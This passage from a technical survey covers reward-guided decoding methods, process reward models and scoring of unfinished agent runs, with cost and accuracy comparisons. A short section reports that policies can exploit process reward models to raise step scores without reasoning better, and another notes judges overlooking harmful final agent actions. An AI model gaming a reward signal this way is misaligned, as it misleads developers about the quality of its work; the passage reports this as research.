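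As the weight w on the reward increased, the average reward rose up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards at the expense of the whole text. The fall is what one would expect if the prefix scores predict the final score poorly, because with good predictions, more weight should not have lowered the reward.

### Writing ahead before scoring

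Another approach is to write a continuation for each candidate token and score the longer text. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) treat generation as a search problem in which a function scores how promising each path is. They observe that many such functions cannot evaluate unfinished text. For example, nobody can tell from the opening words whether a response will be harmless and stay under ten words.

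Their program therefore takes the k most probable candidates, extends each by l tokens with greedy decoding, and scores the extended texts. It adds λ times each score to the log probability of the text up to the candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest total. It then discards the extensions and repeats the process for the next token. With k = 10 and l = 32, each token of the final response requires about 320 extra passes through the language model.

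The method works well for rules that a program can check. When Huang and colleagues asked for sentences containing certain keywords, the share that included all of them rose from 62% to 80% with the model Falcon-7B and from 30% to 51% with the smaller Dolly. The share of Falcon's summaries that kept to ten words rose from 16% to 73%. These texts are short enough that a 32-token extension gives the scoring function the complete or nearly complete text it needs. For a chat answer of several hundred tokens, most extended texts would still be incomplete.

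With a learned reward model for harmlessness, all responses to one set of harmful questions counted as harmless, against 43% without steering and 63% with a safety instruction in the prompt. But the same reward lowered the share of helpful answers on a separate set of helpfulness prompts from 33% to 23%. A reward that combined both qualities gave 100% harmless responses on the first set and 67% helpful answers on the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows generation and leave the problem for future work.

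*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal et al., 2024) continues each candidate token to the end of the response, at least in principle. Since the reward comes only at the end, it defines a candidate token's value as the expected final score if a good policy writes the rest. The frozen model is not such a policy, and its continuations undervalue tokens that a better model could use well. Transfer Q therefore uses a second model already trained on human preferences, for instance with DPO.

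The baseline model proposes ten next tokens and generates one continuation for each. The reward model scores the ten resulting responses, and the program samples a token with probability proportional to the baseline's probability times exp(score/α), where a smaller α gives the score more weight. If the baseline was trained for a different reward, the program also corrects for the difference by multiplying each score by the ratio of the continuation's probability under the desired policy to its probability under the baseline.

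With complete continuations, the reward model scores only finished responses, so Theorem 1 does not apply. But computation grows with the square of the response's length. A 128-token response takes about 81,000 passes through the language model, over 600 times as many as ordinary generation. One continuation per candidate also gives a noisy estimate. If all ten candidates are equally good and their final scores have a standard deviation of 1 across continuations, the highest-scoring one will appear 1.5 points better than average by luck. Averaging several continuations per candidate would reduce this noise but multiply the computation by the number of continuations.

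### Accepting segments and dropping candidates

CARDS scores the text less often, at the ends of segments. A segment ends where the reference model becomes very uncertain about the next token, or at a limit such as 32 tokens. The reward model scores the whole text up to that point, and the program accepts the new segment with probability

exp( (r(x, prefix) − threshold) / β ), or 1 if this is larger than 1

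If the method rejects the segment, it discards only that segment and writes another. The threshold rises steadily through the response towards a target score. If the threshold starts at 1 and reaches a target of 4 after 128 tokens, it is 2.5 after 64. The method accepts a text that scores 2.0 at that point 61% of the time with β = 1, but only 0.7% with β = 0.1.

Working in segments can take much less computation than generating whole responses. Suppose a response has eight segments of 16 tokens, and each attempt at a segment succeeds one time in four. The program generates four versions of each segment on average, which takes 512 language-model passes and 32 reward-model passes. If it generated whole responses instead, all eight segments would have to succeed in the same attempt, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average.

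The saving depends on the prefix scores. Rejection sampling samples exactly from the target distribution when it tests complete responses, but to do the same when testing segments, it would need β · log W in place of the reward model's score. The threshold is also a weak point because Li and colleagues set its starting value partly from the reward model's score for the prompt alone, which the training labels do not determine. If developers use one target score for all prompts, the prompt offsets also make the test stricter for some prompts than others, so a prompt with a low offset can cause many rejections even if the answers are good.

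Li and colleagues report that the reward model they use in CARDS stays accurate on semantically complete segments. But *TreeBoN* (2024), which describes a tree search over partial responses, reports that in responses longer than 128 tokens, the reward after a third of the response had little correlation with the final reward, even at the end of a complete segment. CARDS may therefore work only on short answers, although it would save the most computation on long ones.

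Speculative Rejection tries to reduce the computation best-of-N needs by dropping weak candidates early. For instance, a program could start 16 responses of 128 tokens and keep the higher-scoring half after 32, 64 and 96 tokens. It would generate 960 tokens instead of 2,048, but run the reward model 30 times instead of 16. If the early cuts never removed the response that would have won, the result would be as good as best-of-16.

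If the early scores are noise, the program keeps two responses at random and returns the better one. In a normal distribution, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With the same computation, the program could have written seven complete responses and returned the best, which is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. Dropping candidates early is worse than best-of-N with fewer candidates unless the early scores are reasonably informative for the task.

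Quamar and colleagues tested this more recently with a blockwise search, which generates several versions of each 32-token block and keeps the best. In their illustration, the search can split a budget of twelve blocks across four successive positions as 3, 3, 3 and 3 or as 6, 3, 2 and 1. Either way, it generates as much text as three complete responses. The search cannot undo a bad early choice, so the team also built a version that keeps several prefixes at each step.

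With the same amount of computation as best-of-30, the front-loaded schedule did better for all eight language models on both of the team's harmlessness datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the schedule's answers to the model's ordinary ones 78.0% of the time on the first dataset and 89.4% on the second, compared with 68.7% and 75.4% for best-of-30. Across all models and both datasets, the gains ranged from about 1 to 14 percentage points. For these tasks, scoring unfinished text and choosing again at each block was a better use of computation than scoring only complete responses. The method also beat best-of-30 on school mathematics with seven of the eight models, but there the team used a reward model trained to find errors in individual steps, so those results are weak evidence about trajectory-level models.

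### What the methods cost and how well they work

The table below compares the work needed to produce one 128-token response. One language-model pass adds one token to one text. The figures for CARDS and Speculative Rejection use the assumptions in the examples above.

| Method | Language-model passes | Reward-model scores | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 128 | 0 | Nothing |
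| Best-of-16 | 2,048 | 16 | Complete responses |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | 128 | 1,280 | Every candidate prefix |
| DeAL, 10 candidates, 32 tokens ahead | about 41,000 | 1,280 | Longer prefixes, or complete text if it is short |
| Transfer-Q, 10 complete continuations | about 81,000 | 1,280 | Complete responses |
| Transfer-Q, continuations of 20 tokens | about 26,000 | 1,280 | Longer prefixes |
| CARDS | 512 | 32 | Prefixes at segment ends |
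| Speculative Rejection | 960 | 30 | Prefixes, then the last two complete responses |

The number of passes does not translate directly into time, because a graphics processor can extend many texts at once. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, timed ARGS, Transfer-Q and CARDS on one processor, with a language model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each. They also compared the answers to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness with those of a DPO model, using GPT-4 as the judge:

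| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus half of ties | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 87.1 |

All three methods lost to DPO more often than they won. ARGS was the fastest and the weakest, and Transfer-Q scored seven points higher than ARGS but took 17 times as long.

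The implementation of Transfer-Q that Xu and colleagues used cut continuations off after 20 tokens to save time, so this is not a fair test of complete continuations. At the tenth token of a 128-token answer, the reward model was scoring only about 30 tokens. Transfer-Q therefore did much of the extra computation needed to look ahead but still relied on scores of partial responses. Even with the shortened continuations, it took about a second per token.

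The methods' developers reported different results. Chakraborty and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated Transfer-Q's answers at least as good as DPO's 70% to 77% of the time. Those figures count ties as successes, and the team used the DPO model itself as Transfer-Q's baseline, so the steering started from DPO's level. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS got a slightly higher average reward than DPO, 5.98 against 5.65, but they again used the same reward model to steer and to measure. Their DPO model was also very repetitive, with a diversity score of 0.096 against 0.322 for ARGS, which suggests that it was a weak comparison.

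Li and colleagues claim that CARDS reduces generation time by about 70% compared with existing methods of this kind, but Xu and colleagues found that it took 11 times as long as ARGS. Different thresholds and reward models may explain part of the difference, because they affect how many segments the program rejects, and generation time depends heavily on that number. Xu and colleagues were presenting a competitor to all three methods, so their comparison also needs independent confirmation.

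ARGS had more trouble with longer responses. Xu and colleagues ran it with Tulu 2 models on AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts call for longer responses. The weight of 1.5 that Khanov and colleagues had used for LLaMA led to gibberish. The largest weight that avoided it was 0.4, which gives the reward model much less influence. Xu and colleagues suspect the cause is inaccurate scores for partial responses. Errors could also build up, because each badly chosen token becomes part of the prefix for the next choice and takes the text further from the reward model's training data.

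### Stopping the sampling instead of the response

Best-of-N can also save computation without scoring unfinished text, by generating fewer complete responses for easy prompts. Singh and Chowdhury do this for questions with a definite final answer. Their program generates one response at a time, extracts its answer and stops once the evidence shows that the language model gives one answer more than half the time.

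To decide when to stop, the program places imaginary bets on each answer it has found. Each answer starts with a capital of 1. After every further response, the program multiplies that capital by

1 + λ · (X − ½)

where X is 1 if the new response gives the same answer and 0 if it does not. The stake λ may depend on earlier responses and their reward scores but not on the new one. If an answer's true share is at most one half, these bets do not make money on average, so a large capital is strong evidence of a majority. For an error rate of 5%, the first answer that appears needs a capital of 40, and later answers need more, so that the total risk over all answers stays within 5%. With λ = 1.6, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.8, and seven agreements in a row after the first response are enough.

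The number of responses needed depends on the prompt. With the best possible stakes, an answer the model gives 90% of the time needs about ten responses, while one it gives 60% of the time needs about 180. The reward model helps set the stakes, so bad scores delay the decision but do not raise the error rate above 5%. If the program reaches its limit without a decision, it returns the answer with the largest share of responses, weighted by their reward scores.

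With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the ArmoRM reward model and a limit of 512 responses, this method was 8.2 points more accurate on MATH-500 than best-of-N and used a 61.7% smaller budget. Much of the gain in accuracy may come from counting answers, which protects against a single overrated response, rather than from stopping early. The guarantee also covers only the answer the language model usually gives. If the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, the program will quickly settle on it. The method also needs answers that a program can match with one another, so it does not suit summaries or letters.

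## Locating errors in long answers and agent runs

A single final score also makes mistakes hard to find. Suppose two ten-step solutions both end in the wrong answer. One is based on a misreading of the problem in the first step, while the other is correct until a sign error in the last line, where a minus sign is missing. A reward model may give both the same low score, although the second needs only one correction. A solution with a high score can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

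Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, counted how often this happens. Twelve open language models wrote solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets, and experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in each. The table gives the share of solutions that had the right final answer but contained an error:

| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
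|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, about half of the solutions with correct final answers contain faulty reasoning, which a reward for the final answer alone would reinforce. These shares exclude about 30% of the solutions, which the team discarded during labelling, mostly because too few experts agreed on them.

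### Outcome labels and step labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model to test whether the step labels used to train process reward models are worth collecting. They trained two reward models without preference pairs, and both make a prediction after every step. The outcome-supervised model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, so all steps of a solution share one label. The process-supervised model learns to predict whether all the steps so far are correct.

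The outcome labels took almost no effort to produce, since every answer in GSM8K is a whole number that a program can check. For the step labels, people compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After removing unreliable labellers and ambiguous problems, the team had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 steps.

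The team then had the language model write 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one, either by majority vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model:

| Training of the language model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
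| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process-supervised model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome-supervised model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final-answer rewards produced about as many right answers as imitation did, but more of those answers had a wrong step in their reasoning. The two reward models differed little. The last column is noisy because it comes from 200 solutions per system. The 4.4% would be 0.6% if two raters had to agree on an error and 8.3% if one rater were enough. The process-supervised model started from the outcome-supervised model's parameters, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

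The outcome-supervised model's judgments of single steps matched the human step labels better than they matched the outcome labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset, and the ProcessBench counts may explain why. On GSM8K, solutions with right answers nearly always have right steps, so a faulty step rarely gets a positive outcome label. On Omni-MATH, half of the solutions with right answers contain a faulty step, which would get a positive label.

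In early experiments, the team also used reward models to choose after each step instead of among finished solutions. This raised the share of wrong answers by one to two percentage points, even though the models had learned to score unfinished solutions.

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a set of labels for the steps of model-written solutions to the harder MATH problems. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with first showing that a process reward model's checks improve mathematical reasoning.

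*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) extended the idea to long prose, where there is usually no final answer to check. According to earlier research that the paper cites, people find it hard to compare two texts reliably when each has several kinds of fault. If one answer invents a date and the other repeats itself, a reader choosing between them has to decide which fault is worse. Marking each faulty passage and naming its fault avoids that decision, and the labels show where each problem is.

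### How developers make step labels

Human labels are the most direct, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution, and added up to two more until three agreed. The experts initially hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three experts agreed on the error's location in only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in the dataset.

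Developers can use rollouts instead of an expert to label each step. They sample N continuations from the end of the step, much as Hwang and Kim did at two points in each solution, and use the fraction K/N that reach the right answer as the label. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, two methods from 2024, produce labels this way. With 16 rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution, the model writes about 72 times as much text as the solution contains.

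These labels have random errors. If the true chance of success from a step is 50%, 6 to 10 successes in 16 rollouts are common, so the label may be 0.38 or 0.63. The labels also have a systematic error that more rollouts cannot remove, because they measure whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. A strong model may notice and repair a mistake, which gives the wrong step a high label, and a weak model may fail after a correct step, which gives that step a low label. A continuation that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also counts as a success.

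A developer can also use a stronger language model to find the first error. This takes one reading of the solution instead of many continuations, but a model trained on the resulting labels also learns the stronger model's mistakes. GenPRM, which *PRO-Step* describes, writes out its reasons before it labels a step, so a person can at least check them. In some fields, a program can check the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent research that trains step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

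### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests error finding on 3,400 solutions. A model must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The correct answer is 152. The solution being checked correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get −28°. The fourth step replaces −28° with 28°, which is valid because cos(−θ) = cos θ.

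The fourth step applies a true rule to a wrong value, so it is unclear whether the step should count as correct. Zheng and colleagues avoid such disputes by asking only for the first error.

The F1 score combines the accuracy on flawed solutions with the accuracy on flawless ones:

F1 = 2 · a_flawed · a_flawless / (a_flawed + a_flawless)

A model that approves everything scores 0, because it never finds an error. A model with 90% accuracy on flawless solutions and 50% on flawed ones scores 64. A model gets no credit for naming the step after the first error.

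When the benchmark appeared in December 2024, the available open process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, did poorly, especially on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. They scored below general language models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to criticise each step, and below a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on PRM800K's human labels. This is some evidence against rollout labels, though the models also differed in other ways.

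Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a later model trained on step labels, averages 78.3 over the four sets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still ranks the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model in its comparison first overall. The paper's own method beats that model by 4.2% on the MATH problems, and beats an ordinary process reward model trained in the same setup by 9.2%. A model trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations got a very low F1, and the paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

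### Doubts about process reward models

A policy can exploit the errors of a process reward model, as it can with any reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can raise their step scores without reasoning better, and calls it problematic to use these scores as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes the same objection and replaces the learned judge with program checks on each operation. A policy cannot exploit these checks in the same way, but they cover only what a program can specify in advance.

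Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, add that a raw step score is hard to interpret because nobody can say whether 0.6, for example, is the right score for a step. The first error has a definite position, so they use the process reward model only to find it. Their training method, VPPO, gives a correct solution a reward of 1. A wrong solution gets a smaller reward at the end of its correct opening steps and nothing after that, so training no longer penalises good steps for a later mistake. VPPO also provides a training signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

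Wrong solutions often contain steps worth keeping. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and these steps made up 34% of the solution on average. The team also had a model attempt each of 30 competition problems 32 times. For eight problems on which all 32 attempts failed, the model found the right answer when it continued from the correct opening steps of a failed attempt.

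That last result is weaker than it seems. With up to 32 openings and 32 continuations from each, the model had as many as 1,024 further attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time will fail all of its first 32 attempts 91% of the time, but 1,024 fresh attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time, even without the openings. Liu and colleagues report that VPPO beat both final-answer rewards and earlier uses of process reward models on several mathematics benchmarks. But VPPO still gives the full reward to every response with a correct final answer, even if some of its steps are wrong.

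Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, respond to a different doubt, that a single step score gives no indication of when to trust it. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts two numbers after each step. One is the probability μ that a continuation will succeed. The other, κ, sets how narrow the range of plausible probabilities around μ is. The uncertainty of the prediction is then

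σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

For μ = 0.5, σ is 0.22 when κ = 4 and 0.05 when κ = 100. The team trains the model to assign a high probability to the observed count of successful rollouts, such as 8 out of 16, and penalises a high κ when μ differs from the observed fraction.

Li and colleagues object that ordinary training treats K/N as the true probability. The objection is only partly fair, because the usual cross-entropy loss is the binomial log-likelihood of the same count, negated and divided by N, up to a constant. The sampling noise therefore averages out over enough similar examples. The more important addition is κ, which lets a program treat two steps with equal scores differently.

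The team tested this on mathematics problems with images, using the reward models to choose among 16 solutions. BetaPRM chose correctly more often than an ordinary process reward model, by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the base model. A second method used the uncertainty to decide when one solution was reliably ahead and it could stop. Until then, it rewrote doubtful solutions from a suspect step. This method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating all 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate on every benchmark.

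BetaPRM did not find errors better than the ordinary model. On a test with human step labels, its overall F1 was between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher. Both learned from rollout counts, which measure how often the model writing the answer can recover from a step rather than whether the step is right. Estimating how uncertain a count is does not correct this systematic difference.

### Judging complete agent runs

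A score for an agent's complete run arrives after the agent has acted, so a low score cannot undo a deleted file or a sent message. Runs also use a lot of compute, often between 10 and more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, according to Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) in *Divergent Paths*. Step labels are harder to define than in mathematics, because an action such as opening a file is neither correct nor incorrect in itself. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers have to estimate the worth of such an action from how runs end.

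In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (April 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how well existing models judge completed agent runs. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 preference pairs. Each pair contains two runs on the same task with the same tools, and the judge must pick the better one. The tasks cover planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of harmful requests, and cases where the tools are irrelevant or missing. A panel of language models labeled the pairs, and people checked a sample of 291.

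The best language-model judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%, and the best scalar reward model, INF-ORM, averaged 69.21%. The Llama-based 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model beat INF-ORM by 12 points on ordinary benchmarks but scored 65.88% here. A high score on chat answers therefore poorly predicts how well a reward model judges agents.

Scalar reward models scored 49% to 59% on refusals, close to guessing, while GPT-5 reached 84.8%. There are only 51 refusal pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but this gap is too large to be chance. Local faults also had little effect on some judges' overall assessments. Some overlooked a harmful final action if many harmless and helpful ones came before it. Others preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, or gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged.

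Accuracy was stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell as inputs got longer. Above 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than guessing. That result may rest on little data, because the longest single run in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens. Inputs above 32,000 tokens probably occur only when a judge reads two long runs together, and few pairs are that long. But most real agent runs are longer than any in the benchmark.

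### Predicting how a run will end

Two recent methods try to predict the result while the agent is still working. Both rely on success labels, which record whether finished runs achieved their goal, rather than on preference pairs.

In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026), a language-model judge reads several unfinished coding-agent runs on one task and scores them against weighted criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug or tested its change. The judge writes these criteria using lessons from earlier tasks. A stronger model derives the lessons by comparing runs that passed the tests with runs that failed, and the team keeps a lesson only if it makes the judge agree with the tests more often.

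The method, called CER, needs only the right order among runs on the same task. As with the offset c(x) in ordinary reward models, an error common to all of them does no harm. CER extends the most promising runs and drops the others, and the agent finishes the one that scores highest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the results with eight candidates were:

| Choice among candidates | Solved, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens per task | Solved, Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens per task |
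|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 3.2 million | 64.5% | 0.6 million |
| Best rival judge, complete runs | 63.4% | 26.0 million | 69.4% | 5.4 million |
| CER, 20-step budget | 64.8% | 4.0 million | 68.6% | 1.9 million |
| CER, 60-step budget | 67.6% | 9.1 million | 71.4% | 5.0 million |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 25.2 million | 78.6% | 5.1 million |

With Nemotron, CER did better on partial runs than its best rival did on complete ones, and it used far fewer tokens. The token savings were smaller with Qwen. Yao and colleagues observe that coding agents correct small missteps but rarely give up a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug, which makes early prediction feasible. By contrast, Hwang and Kim found that some mathematics solutions recovered from errors late.

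OpenHands Critic, a trained model that predicts success from unfinished runs, did much worse. The Nemotron runs it chose solved 57.8% to 60.4% of the tasks, about the same as runs chosen at random. Yao and colleagues suspect that such critics perform poorly on agents other than those they were trained on.

The team also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with CER's scores, stopping every run after 40 steps. It solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% after training on complete runs with test results, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The token figure excludes preparing the criteria, which required a stronger model and finished, tested runs. The 1.9-point lead is uncertain because the confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

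During this training, CER's scores ordered pairs of runs the same way as the test results only 60.9% of the time. Some disagreements are surely errors by the judge. Others may reflect real progress in a run that later failed, or the effect of steps after the cut. CER also distinguished between runs with the same test result. The tests gave every run the same result in 34.3% of groups, which leaves nothing to learn from, while CER set aside only 9.9% of its groups.

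In an October paper, Gill and colleagues use a small trained network, Precog-RM, instead of a written judgment. An existing text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, and Precog-RM combines these lists into one point for the whole run. For a new task, the program averages the points of a few successful runs and, separately, those of a few failed ones. It then estimates a run's chance of success from the distances between its point and the two averages. During training, the team cut the runs to be classified short at random so that the method would work on unfinished runs.

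The program stops a run when the predicted probability of success or of failure passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of the runs on a customer-service benchmark and predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those, which saved 20% of all steps. On a benchmark of function calls, it stopped 37% of the runs, was correct for 90% of those, and saved 16% of all steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the share of steps saved but cut the accuracy to 74% and 77%, which is below the threshold and so suggests that the predictions are somewhat overconfident.

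On AgentClinic, where agents diagnose simulated patients, accuracy stayed near chance at every threshold. The network was also less confident there, and with a threshold of 0.8 it stopped only 25% of the runs, compared with 69% and 56% on the other two benchmarks. But when given a complete successful run and a complete failed one, it ranked the successful run higher 78% to 87% of the time, depending on the agent. The decisive evidence in these cases may come late in the run.

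The team also used the predictor to stop runs early while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the customer-service tasks, with the predicted result serving as the reward for each stopped run. Ordinary training raised the success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. The most conservative setting reached 35.6% with 10% less computation, and a more aggressive one reached 31.9% with 47% less. With three training runs per setting and standard deviations of two to four points, the 0.6-point gain is within the noise, but the 3.1-point loss may be real. The predictor requires finished runs of the same task with known results. Reinforcement learning produces these because it repeats each task many times, but someone who gives an agent a new task usually has none.

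## What the score of a partial response should mean

Any method that predicts how a partial response will score once finished must assume which model will write the rest. PPO's critic assumes the current policy will, Transfer-Q assumes a model already trained on preferences will, and rollout labels in mathematics assume the model that sampled the endings will. The score of a partial response therefore depends on the assumed model, and different assumptions can rank the same two partial responses in opposite orders.

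Suppose the reference model continues a response from one of two prefixes. From prefix A, the finished response scores 6 half the time and −6 the other half. From prefix B, it always scores 4. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers in a counterexample. The table shows each prefix's score under four definitions. The soft value depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty.

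| Meaning of the score | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of belonging to the winning response | 44% | 56% |
| Expected score if the reference model continues | 0 | 4 |
| Score of the best continuation | 6 | 4 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Soft value, β = 10 | 1.7 | 4 |

### The chance of belonging to the winning response

The simplest remedy for Theorem 1 is to train on prefixes. In the paper that proved the theorem, Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair to the same number of tokens and let the prefixes inherit the label. For each length i, the loss is

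Lᵢ = −log σ( r(x, first i tokens of the winner) − r(x, first i tokens of the loser) )

The method is called PARGS, for "partial alignment as reward-guided sampling". Training on every prefix would take a lot of compute, so PARGS uses a random sample of them. On summaries, a sample as large as the original dataset gave an average reward of 1.64, a sample one and a half times as large gave 2.32, and larger samples made little further difference.

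Lemma 2 of the paper describes what these scores converge to with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model:

σ( r(x, prefix 1) − r(x, prefix 2) ) = P( response 1 is preferred to response 2, given x and the two prefixes )

In the example, suppose each pair in the data has one response that the reference model wrote from A and one that it wrote from B, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A response that scores 6 beats one that scores 4 in 88% of comparisons, and a response that scores −6 almost never does. The response from A therefore wins 44% of the time, which puts A's score 0.24 below B's.

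The lemma cannot hold for every dataset, however flexible the model. If we add a prefix C from which every response scores 0, A and C tie, because a 6 beats a 0 as often as a −6 loses to it. B beats C 98% of the time. Fitting the tie requires equal scores for A and C, which would mean that B also beats A 98% of the time, but the actual rate is only 56%. No single score per prefix fits all three comparisons, so training produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

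Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper criticises PARGS on other grounds. Its counterexample needs only three comparisons, which these answers to the question about Australia's capital illustrate:

- "Canberra is the capital." beats "Australia's capital is Canberra, I think."
- "Australia's capital is Canberra, I think." beats "Canberra is the capital of Austria."
- "Australia's capital is Canberra, I think." beats "Canberra is in New Zealand."

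An answer that begins with "Canberra" wins one of the three comparisons and loses two. PARGS therefore learns that this first word has a one in three chance of winning and scores it log 2 (about 0.69) below "Australia's", even though the best answer begins with "Canberra".

How serious this is depends on who wrote the responses. If the reference model wrote them, two bad endings out of three are reasonable evidence that it often goes wrong after "Canberra". If people or other language models wrote them, the proportion of bad endings is weak evidence about the model that the program will steer.

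PARGS also has a different target policy from RLHF. Rashid and colleagues prove that its next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies, one for prefixes of length i and one for prefixes of length i − 1. Each policy is optimal for responses that end at its own length. Rashid and colleagues argue that no length's policy is better than another's and that the ratio is a compromise needed to keep the method tractable. But people judged complete responses, which is a good reason to prefer the policy for complete responses if one can approximate it.

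### The expected score if the reference model continues

Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, defines the value of a prefix as

V(prefix) = E[ r(x, y) ], with the rest of y drawn from π_ref

The team trains a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict this number. In the variant called CD-FUDGE, which adapts an older method, the reference model writes complete responses, an ordinary reward model scores only these complete responses, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average final score over all the ways the response might continue, so the scorer learns the expectation even though each training example has only one ending.

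The other variant, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's expected score equals the average expected score one token later:

V(prefix) = sum over next tokens v of π_ref(v | x, prefix) · V(prefix + v)

Training pushes the scorer's outputs to satisfy this equation at each token and to match the reward model at the end. The responses can come from any source, but the method needs the reference model's next-token probabilities. (Temporally coherent training, which the next section describes, also aims at an expectation.)

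To generate text, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate token v by exp(V(prefix + v)/β). Mudgal and colleagues prove that this gives the best trade-off between the expected final score and the divergence at the next token. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the one used in RLHF. The expected score is calculated as if steering stopped after the next token, but the program will steer every later token too.

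In the example, suppose the next token after prefix A determines whether the complete response scores 6 or −6. With β = 1, a steered model that reaches A will almost always choose the token that leads to 6, but Controlled Decoding gives A a score of 0. If the reference model picks A and B equally often, the steered model then picks A only 1.8% of the time.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expectation is the optimal score when a search commits to one prefix and returns a single completion drawn from it. If the search collects several completions and selects among them, a prefix's value also depends on what the search has already found. The better of two completions from A scores 3 on average, which is less than B's 4, but the best of three scores 4.5. If the search already has a response that scores 4, one more completion from A raises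 the best score by 1 on average, while another from B adds nothing.

### The score of the best continuation

The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues proposes to give each prefix the score of its best possible ending. Its method is FaRMA, short for "faster reward model for alignment". Searching all endings is impossible, so the method relies on a local condition:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens v of V(prefix + v)

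Let V(prefix) be the score of a partial response. If V(prefix) always equals the highest V that can be reached by adding one token, and V equals the reward for complete responses, then V(prefix) is the highest reward that any continuation can reach.

Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a second loss, which is half the squared difference between the two sides of the condition above. The second loss is computed on prefixes of winning responses and uses no preference labels. This approach is close to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that also learns values by taking a maximum over the next action.

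Taking the maximum would be slow with an ordinary reward model, which needs a separate call for each possible token. FaRMA's network has the same output layer as a language model, but it returns a reward instead of a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so one call scores all the candidates.

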